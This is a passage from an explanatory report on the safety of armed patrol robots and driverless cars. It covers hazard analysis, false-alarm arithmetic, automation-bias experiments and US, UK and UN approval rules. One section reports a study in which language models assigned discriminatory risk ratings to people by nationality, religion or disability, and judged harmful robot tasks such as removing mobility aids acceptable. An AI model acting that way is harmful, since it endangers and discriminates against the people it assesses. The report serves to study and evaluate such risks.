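One night a farmer is out looking for a lost goat. He hears the robot, crouches beside a bush and holds his walking stick across his knees. The software labels him as armed. The officer, who is watching six robots, looks at a grainy image with a red box around the man and approves the shot, which kills the farmer.

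Nothing on the robot has broken. The officer has followed the agency's procedure, which is to approve unless he sees a clear reason not to.

### Losses, hazards and who controls what

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's hazard-analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), suits this case because it looks for harm that can arise when no part fails. Their *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile as a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. The software was working as designed, but apparently nobody knew that it could switch missiles.

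*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios.

The purpose is to prevent certain losses. For the patrol robot, these include the death of a harmless person, the death of someone whom the robot could have protected, and the theft of the rifle. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. A dirty camera lens is therefore a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard in itself. The robot has at least three hazards:

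- The rifle can fire while it is pointing at a harmless person.
- Someone is about to kill a person nearby, and the robot does nothing.
- A stranger can reach the loaded rifle.

The control structure shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Here the agency's managers write the rules for firing and decide how many robots each officer watches. The officer gives or withholds permission to fire. The software steers the robot, aims the rifle and pulls the trigger. It sends back an image and a label to the officer, who sends reports to the managers.

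Each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the current situation. The officer's picture comes almost entirely from the robot, and the managers' picture comes from the officer. So if the agency does not investigate each shooting, it will record the farmer as an armed intruder and count his death as evidence that the system works.

### Four ways an order can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas say that an order can be unsafe in only four ways. The table applies them to two of the officer's orders.

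| Kind of unsafe action | Permission to fire | Order to lock the rifle |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An attacker is shooting at someone, and the officer withholds permission | The robot has fallen over near a path, and the rifle stays live |
| Given wrongly | The person is harmless | An attacker is still shooting at someone |
| Mistimed | The attacker has already surrendered | The rifle has already fired |
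| Wrong duration | Permission stays open and covers the next person the rifle tracks | The lock releases while a technician is repairing the robot |

The farmer's death belongs under "given wrongly". The entry describes the person's true state, not the officer's belief, because the last step of the analysis is to work out why that belief was wrong.

The killing has several possible explanations. The label may have been wrong, or it may have led the officer to mistake a stick in the image for a rifle. The video may have been delayed, so that the farmer had already put the stick down. The officer may not have known something that somebody else did, such as that the farmer's family had called to say he was out there. The procedure also made approval the default. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that if an organisation instructs its staff to trust software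 more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not from one operator's bias.

STPA also covers safe orders that the system carries out badly. Suppose the officer correctly approves firing at an attacker, whose path then crosses a bystander's. If the tracking software confuses the two, the rifle follows the bystander and still has permission to fire. As with the Navy's missile, the weapon does something the person giving the order did not know it could do.

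The analysis shows what could go wrong but not how often, because Leveson and Thomas deliberately consider the worst case and do not estimate probabilities. The agency needs a separate calculation to estimate how many harmless people the robot might kill.

### Why software might misjudge a crouching man

*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) reports that about 85 percent of the people in MS COCO, a widely used collection of images for training detectors, are upright, and that detectors perform worse on extreme postures. *Gun Source and Muzzle Head Detection* (2020) found that a person detector had trouble with shooters lying flat, a pose very rare in the training data. The detector in *Toward Building Safer Smart Homes for the People with Disabilities* (2020) missed people in very dark or blurred images, which humans would struggle with too.

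At night in a desert, people crouch, lie down to sleep and wrap themselves in blankets, which hide the outline of the body. Newer detectors are probably better than those of 2020, and a thermal camera would help in the dark. But these findings are about software failing to detect people, whereas the farmer died because software detected him and wrongly labelled him as armed. The findings show that detectors get worse when a scene differs from their training images, but they don't measure how often a detector would mistake a stick for a rifle.

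Failing to detect a person is also dangerous. If the software misses a child asleep behind an attacker, the child's presence will not stop it from firing.

A perfect gun detector would not solve the problem either, because an armed person is not necessarily a threat. Ranchers, hunters and the agency's own staff carry guns. If 5 in 1,000 of the people the robot meets carry a gun lawfully, even a perfect detector would flag 50 harmless people in 10,000 encounters. More training images would not correct this, because the flaw is in what the agency asked the software to detect.

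### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is an armed threat, and that the detector catches 99 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people. In 10,000 encounters:

1. The robot meets 10 threats and 9,990 harmless people.
2. The detector flags about 9.9 of the threats.
3. It also flags about 100 of the harmless people.
4. Of roughly 110 alarms, 9.9 are real, or about 9 percent.

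If the officer rejects 95 percent of the false alarms, he wrongly approves shooting about 5 people. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless people approved for shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9% | 5 |
| The officer rejects only 70% of false alarms | 100 | 9% | 30 |
| The false alarm rate is 0.1% | 10 | 50% | 0.5 |
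| The detector catches only 90% of threats | 100 | 8% | 5 |
| 1 person in 100 is a threat | 99 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 person in 10,000 is a threat | 100 | 1% | 5 |

The number of harmless people approved for shooting is roughly the number of encounters multiplied by the false alarm rate and the officer's error rate, so halving either rate halves the number of deaths. The share of threats that the detector catches doesn't affect how many harmless people are shot, although a manufacturer might well advertise that figure.

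When threats are rarer, the robot shoots fewer of them but about as many harmless people. With the original figures, the officer approves shooting up to 10 real threats and 5 harmless people. If only 1 person in 10,000 is a threat, he approves shooting at most one real threat and still 5 harmless people.

The agency could measure the false alarm rate before arming the robot by running it without a rifle for a season, sending agents to check the alarms, and counting how many of the people they find are harmless. The result would hold only for that place and season, since hunters or a new camp could change the rate.

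The risk could also fall heavily on one person. Suppose the farmer walks past the robot 200 nights a year and his stick triggers an alarm on half of them. If officers wrongly approve 5 percent of those alarms, and each decision is independent, the farmer has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving the year. In practice, officers might recognise him, but only if the same ones are on duty and the image is clear.

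### How often an officer would wrongly approve

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. It contributed to the Patriot crews' mistakes in 2003, and researchers have since tried to measure it in experiments.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained.

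Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. The study compared different people, so it does not show what happens when one person learns more, but the higher rate in the middle group might suggest that a short training course could make an officer too trusting.

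Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also got only about 2.7 of five practice questions right, hardly better than guessing, so deferring was often reasonable. An officer who is good at reading night images would have less reason to defer.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and education. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft for themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, 8.3 percent of the cadets' answers followed it (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent), compared with 18.2 percent of the public's (15.0 to 21.3 percent).

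The figures probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because the number of trials suggests that the figures include cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. The cadets may have done better because they had more training with AI, but they also took the test three years after the public did and were better at identifying aircraft to begin with. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not show that military training made the difference.

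*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they chose whether to fire a simulated missile. In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed it 67.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

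The researchers say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Once the symbol had disappeared, nothing in the image showed whether the people were civilians, whereas the officer can look again for a rifle. Participants were also less likely to reverse a decision that people were civilians, so the overall figures overstate how often people would make the mistake that killed the farmer.

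The officer would wrongly approve about 8 of the 100 if he followed false alarms as often as the cadets did, 18 if he followed them as often as the public did, and 58 to 67 if he followed them as often as Holbrook's participants did. These figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that the assumed 5 is optimistic.

The invented case also differs from all three experiments in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Participants answered before they received the advice, while the officer sees the red box from the start, which could make him more likely to agree with it. But 91 percent of the robot's alarms are false, while only about half the advice in the experiments was wrong. An officer who learns that most alarms are false may become very reluctant to approve any, including the real ones.

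As with driver assistance, better software could make the person supervising it less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent but the officer wrongly approved 30 percent of the false alarms, he would still approve shooting 3 harmless people, down from 5.

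There is some evidence that people resist a machine's advice on killing. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. But people do not always notice what influences them, so these accounts are weak evidence of what they would do. The officer also faces mainly a question of fact, and he may believe a computer's report that a man has a gun even if he distrusts its moral advice.

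A safety case for the robot would need an estimate of the officer's error rate. These experiments could not provide one, so the agency would have to test its own officers on its own images, both at three in the morning and at noon.

### When the radio link fails

A driverless car that loses contact with its remote staff can usually stop. The patrol robot can stop too, but this leaves a loaded rifle unattended in the desert, where a child may approach it or somebody may steal it. Its safe state therefore has to cover the rifle as well as the robot's movement.

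The most important rule is that permission to fire must end when the link does. The officer's console could send a signal several times a second while he holds down a switch, and the rifle could lock if the signals stop. If the robot waits even one second before it treats the link as lost, an automatic rifle firing 600 rounds a minute can fire 10 more rounds. Limiting each permission to a single shot would avoid this.

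What the robot should do next depends on whether it can still walk. If it can, it could return to base with the rifle locked, but it would pass people unsupervised on the way. If it has fallen, it should stay where it is, with a lock that a passer-by cannot open, and the agency should send someone to collect it. That person needs a light or a mechanical flag on the rifle showing that it is locked. Leveson and Thomas warn that software is often written on the assumption that an earlier command succeeded, and a technician who relies on a "locked" message from the console would be making the same assumption.

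An attacker could jam the radio to disarm the robot. But on an ordinary patrol there is usually nobody nearby for it to defend, so a locked rifle seldom leaves anyone in danger. The harm could be much greater at a camp the robot was guarding, as it was at the Gaza fence in 2023.

### If a language model judged the risk

The robot in this case uses a detector trained to find people and weapons. A manufacturer could also add a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to plan patrols or decide whom to investigate. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how such models might behave.

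One test gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B a sentence in which a security patrol officer rates a person as low, medium or high risk. The sentence described the person only by a characteristic such as nationality, religion or disability, so there was no legitimate basis for rating anyone differently. GPT-3.5 gave almost everyone a near-zero probability of being high risk, but gave an Iraqi person about 50 percent. Mistral 7B gave an average of about 40 percent, with some of its highest ratings going to Black, Arab, Palestinian, Muslim and deaf people and some of its lowest to Japanese and British people.

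Azeem and colleagues also gave models harmful instructions, such as taking away people's mobility aids. They counted a model as unsafe if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible, or one impossible task as feasible. Every model failed this test. They compare the standard to aircraft testing, where one critical failure in a small sample is enough to stop and investigate. The standard is reasonable for deciding whether to put a general-purpose model in charge of a robot, but it does not show how often a model would fail in use.

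The study applies only partly to the patrol robot. The models received text, not camera images, and no robot acted on their answers. Both models in the risk test are several generations old, and newer ones may respond differently. The study also doesn't cover robots without a language model.

Still, the risk test resembles a decision a border agency might want to automate. If a model raised false alarms three times as often for harmless people of one nationality as for others, they would be three times as likely to die in an encounter, provided the officer rejected the same share of alarms for everyone.

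### Comparing the remedies

The table compares four changes, starting from 5 harmless people approved for shooting in 10,000 encounters.

| Change | Effect on the farmer | Harmless people approved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware firing interlock | None, because the officer meant to fire | 5 | May block a shot that would save someone |
| Second sensor | Saves him if it does not also mistake the stick for a gun | 0.5 to 3 | Misses some real threats |
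| Delay before firing | Gives him time to stand up or walk on | Unknown, probably fewer than 5 | Too slow if an attack has begun |
| No weapon | The robot reports him, and agents go to look | 0 | The robot cannot stop an attacker |

A hardware interlock physically blocks the trigger unless certain conditions hold, such as a live radio link and an officer holding down a switch. It protects against software faults and accidental shots, and could enforce the rule about lost links. It does not protect against an officer's mistaken decision to fire. It can also block an action that people need. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented pilots from using reverse thrust unless the aircraft was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels did not spin as the software required, and the aircraft ran off the end. For a patrol robot, a rifle that wrongly stays locked is usually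 less dangerous than one that wrongly unlocks.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the second sensor wrongly confirms 10 percent of the false alarms, independently of the first, 10 remain and the officer approves an average of 0.5 of them. But if half the false alarms come from objects that always fool both sensors, such as metal walking poles, 55 remain and he approves an average of nearly 3.

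A delay gives the farmer time to move and the officer time to think, but it matters how the officer uses that time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the machine's recommendation, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. An officer who spends thirty seconds looking at a red box has already seen the software's judgement. The agency could instead show him each image without a label, mixed with routine images so that he couldn't infer the judgement from an image's arrival, and reveal it only after he had recorded his own. Nobody appears to have tested this for armed robots.

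Removing the rifle is the only one of the four changes that guarantees the robot will not shoot a harmless person. Armed agents who respond to its report could still shoot the farmer by mistake, so the true number of deaths might not be zero. But the agents can call out to him, wait for an answer and look at the stick from another angle.

The rifle would also help in only some of the 10 real threats, because it can save a life only when somebody is in immediate danger and no agent can get there in time. If that is true of one threat in ten, then over 10,000 encounters the robot would have one chance to save a life and would kill about five harmless people. To justify the rifle on those figures, the agency would have to cut the officer's wrong approvals or the false alarms to less than a fifth of the assumed level, and show that it had done so before loading the rifle.

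## Who must approve driverless vehicles and armed robots

No US federal agency has to approve a driverless car before it carries passengers. The manufacturer declares that the car meets the safety standards, which do not cover how well it drives. Britain and a UN forum have chosen approval in advance, but neither scheme was fully working in late 2026. The US military requires senior officials to approve some weapons that can choose their own targets. That rule does not apply to a civilian border agency, which could probably put a rifle on a robot without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

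### A car without a brake pedal

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began selling rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. According to NHTSA, American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates if one appears not to comply.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 cars. Tesla put only dozens on the streets at first, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). The agency wants to know how far Tesla, in certifying the Cybercab, relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

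The brake standard is Tesla's biggest problem, because it requires service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control" and the Cybercab has none. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information. Tesla had to answer them fully and truthfully, under oath, or face penalties of up to $139 million. Among other things, NHTSA asked whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them. Federal law forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

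Tesla replied by 30 October, after an extension. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's public response is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential. *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* (UA.News) reports that the only substantial document still public is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, which does not explain how Tesla certified the brakes or mirrors. NHTSA's chief counsel can still require a public version. The agency has not said that the Cybercab fails any standard.

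Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. This makes some sense, since a brake pedal is useless without a driver, but the quoted requirement contains no exception for driverless cars. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that NHTSA has previously said a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a foot brake to that standard. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing the standard for automated vehicles, which it would hardly need to do if they were already exempt. Tesla's legal argument looks weak, although a court might have to settle it.

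NHTSA may change the pedal requirement before a court rules on it. The Next Web expected the agency to drop the requirement by the end of 2026, while Primary Ignition thought that unlikely before 2028. NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until the change is made.

Tesla could have asked for an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied for one in August 2025 and received it. But exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Elon Musk's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit would not apply to the Cybercab. If NHTSA lets the certification stand, Tesla will avoid the cap that Zoox accepted by applying for an exemption.

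The audit will not show whether the Cybercab can recognise a pedestrian. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none of them tests whether software can do all of the driving. The audit could therefore force a driverless car off the road for lacking a pedal, however well it drives. Tesla's other robotaxis are Model Ys with steering wheels and pedals, so they raise no such legal question, even if their software drives no better. NHTSA deals with bad driving once cars are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

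### Bills that would require more

The federal government is working on rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Two bills in Congress would also make companies write a safety case.

The SELF DRIVE Act covers automated vehicles generally. The draft that a House subcommittee discussed in January 2026 required the safety case to describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, and how the vehicle deals with pedestrians and cyclists, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). It also required companies to report their mileage quarterly, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for the whole industry. At present they can do this properly only for Waymo.

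In return, the version of the bill introduced in February would forbid states to "prohibit in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale or introduction of automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. It is unclear whether California could still have barred Waymo from its freeways under this rule. The state might argue that it was restricting where the cars drove, not their sale, but Waymo could reply that this was a prohibition "in part". Losing the power to impose such restrictions would matter unless NHTSA used its own powers just as quickly.

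The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. A bill on trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, has much broader support and passed the House transport committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show in a safety case that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven vehicle. It would also keep a human operator on board when the vehicle carries dangerous goods or mainly children, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Neither bill appears to have become law by the end of November 2026.

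After the Tempe crash, NHTSA refused to require safety reports, but it promised to reconsider once developers agreed more on how to evaluate them. The United States has since backed a UN regulation that relies on safety cases, so NHTSA's reason for refusing is weaker than it was in 2020.

### Approval before the car is on the road

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before anyone can legally use it as self-driving. The car must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

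The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives. Someone sitting in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on. If nobody on board is in charge, the service also needs a licensed operator. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false safety information. In the United States, prosecutors had to use a general law against false records when Cruise left the dragging out of its report.

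The Act leaves it to later regulations to specify what evidence companies must submit. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose 2022 report the Act largely follows, recommended requiring a safety case. In 2025 ministers said they would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the approval system was not yet in force in late 2026.

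On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for driverless vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that the system may not keep learning in real time. The manufacturer must also show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the car must record safety data that authorities can examine.

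There are two texts because countries belong to different agreements. Regulation 185 uses type approval: one country's authority approves a vehicle model, and the other members that apply the regulation recognise the decision. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members six months from 30 July to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect in about a month.

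The United States does not belong to that agreement but does belong to the one behind the Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). American support for the text therefore has no legal effect in the United States until NHTSA writes a rule. In *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), Gardner expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles into use in Britain.

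| Route | Who decides before launch | Safety case | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | The manufacturer | No | In force; Cybercab audit apparently still open |
| US exemption | NHTSA | No, but the company must argue that the car is safe enough overall | In force; up to 2,500 vehicles a year |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Depends on regulations | Full scheme due in the second half of 2027 |
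| UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 at the earliest |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Depends on each country's system | Yes | Waiting for national rules |

The standard of a careful and competent driver is harder to meet than that of the average driver, which Waymo used in its comparison, and nobody has the mileage figures to measure it directly. Approval authorities will therefore have to rely heavily on the company's own safety case and check its evidence properly, which the Nimrod's outside adviser failed to do. Approving a car once also doesn't guarantee that the software it runs a year later is safe, so the UN requirement for continuous monitoring is at least as important as the first approval.

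### How the Pentagon approves a weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires senior review at two points. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before the military fields it, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy review it again with the under secretary responsible for buying weapons.

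They must be satisfied, among other things, that the weapon lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", partly because no single level suits both a missile interceptor with seconds to act and a rifle that can wait. As a result, an outsider would find it very hard to show that a particular weapon broke the rule.

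The directive also requires realistic tests, including against an adversary who adapts, and new tests when software changes could alter what the weapon does. The Army's 2024 trial of an armed robot dog was an early test, not the basis for a decision to field the robot. If the trial consisted only of firing at static targets, as the Army's spokesman described, it would fall well short of the directive's testing requirements.

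Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other objects, with an operator supervising
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The first exemption would matter for the SENTRY rifle mount that the Marines evaluated. If the mount has the reported "Assign and Forget" mode, a promise to leave that mode off would not be enough to qualify it for the exemption. The second exemption, which probably covers Patriot, a system older than the directive, is harder to defend. The argument for it is that missile defence needs speed and the military has decades of experience with such weapons, but that experience did not prevent the shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

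The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive is a department policy, so the secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. No revision of the 2023 text appears to have been published.

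### The lawyers' review

A treaty requires most countries to check whether new weapons are legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but its military reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

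A rifle on a robot would easily pass the older parts of such a review, because rifles are lawful, but the software is harder to assess. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises the law of war as requiring armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Whether a robot that fires at any person it detects can meet those requirements depends on where it is used. It might meet them in a sealed minefield between two armies, but not in a village. A useful review would therefore approve the weapon only for particular places and uses, much as engineers limit a driverless car to an operational design domain.

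Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. It also does not say when an update makes an existing weapon a new one. A lawyer reading a description of the software release that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses might not have thought it needed a new review.

### A border agency's rifle

American border agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, so the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to them. It would apply if soldiers operated an armed robot at the border. In 2025 the government turned strips of land along the Mexican border into military zones. An armed robot there could need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials if the Army owned it, but not if the Border Patrol did.

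No federal law appears to require a border agency to get outside approval before it arms a robot. The rules that do bind the agency mostly concern the moment the robot fires. The table applies these rules to the invented case of the farmer, as if it had happened in the United States.

| Rule | What it requires | Applied to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's use-of-force policy | A reasonable belief that someone faces imminent death or serious injury | The officer must hold that belief; a label saying "armed" is not enough |
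| Homeland Security's AI directive (2025) | No law-enforcement action based only on an AI system's output | The officer needs his own grounds for firing |
| White House budget office memo on AI (2025) | Testing, an impact assessment, trained staff and human oversight for high-impact AI | The agency must test the detector first, unless its AI chief grants a waiver |
| Fourth Amendment to the Constitution | Force that is objectively reasonable | A court decides after the shooting |
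| UN Basic Principles on firearms (1990) | A warning, lethal force only to protect life, and prompt medical help | Not binding, but hard for a robot to meet |

In the farmer's case, the procedure was to approve the shot unless there was a clear reason not to. That would break the use-of-force policy, which requires a positive reason to believe that someone is in danger. The man had a stick, and even a man crouching alone in the desert with a rifle would not provide such a reason.

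The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to deadly force in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), ruling that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that he threatens death or serious injury. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), it added that courts should judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. This standard allows for honest mistakes if they are reasonable, partly because officers have to make split-second decisions. An officer operating a robot from 40 km away has a weaker claim to that allowance unless somebody near the robot is under attack.

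The officer's knowledge of the software also matters. In the worked example, only 9 percent of alarms were real. Courts do not put a number on probable cause, but an officer who knew that figure could hardly treat an alarm as sufficient grounds to kill. If the agency had never told him, the fault would lie more with the agency. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider the events leading up to a shooting, not only the moment of threat. That should make it easier to argue about how an officer came to rely on an alarm.

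The family may gain little even if it wins such an argument. The Supreme Court refused to let people sue Border Patrol agents personally for unconstitutional force in *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), where an agent had shot a Mexican teenager across the border, and again in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). The family could sue the government for negligence or assault, but the law protects policy choices from such suits, and a court might decide that arming the robot was a policy choice.

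A robot that fired without an officer's approval would fit these rules even less well, because they depend on what an officer reasonably believed and there would be no officer whose belief could be judged. The department's AI directive would probably forbid such a shot because it would be based on software output alone, but the department can withdraw its own directive.

Under the UN principles, officers should identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond. A robot could do this through a loudspeaker, and a warning in a language the farmer understood might well have saved him. The principles also call for medical help at the earliest possible moment. An agent can apply a tourniquet within a minute, but a wounded man with only a robot beside him in the desert would have to wait for someone to arrive.

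Some American cities have an approval step that federal agencies lack. California requires local police to get their elected council's consent before they use military equipment, including armed ground robots. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, but they reversed the decision a week later after protests. Officials had to explain why they wanted this power before they could get it, though the public vote did not test the robots' software.

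### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty.

The members agreed that a group of government experts should develop an "instrument" within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to produce a text rather than just discuss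 one, but the states that oppose a treaty can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, the Ukrainian news site LB reports. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. More states backed that call than wanted binding rules soon, probably because a General Assembly resolution commits nobody to a treaty.

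The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Supporters of a treaty also argue that the technology is advancing faster than negotiations and could spread to criminal groups. The United States has long replied that the law of war already covers these weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. The law of war does cover them, but it does not specify how much control a human must keep, so the dispute remains unsettled.

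A treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a gun that waits for approval and one that does not may be a software setting. After almost 20 years, outsiders do not know whether South Korea's sentry guns had an automatic mode in service. A ban on building such a mode would be easier to check than a ban on using it, but only if inspectors could examine the code.

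Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus process and write one without the countries that object, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Most countries joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five European countries that border Russia have recently withdrawn. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise restrain mainly the states least likely to use them, but it could still discourage companies from making them and allies from buying them.

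The Geneva talks would not settle the border case. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and isolated violence, so it does not cover ordinary policing. The robot in that case also would not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon that the experts adopted in September, because an officer approved the shot. A General Assembly treaty could cover police and border agencies if member states wanted it to, but it would apply to a robot like this one only if it also set rules for remotely operated weapons.
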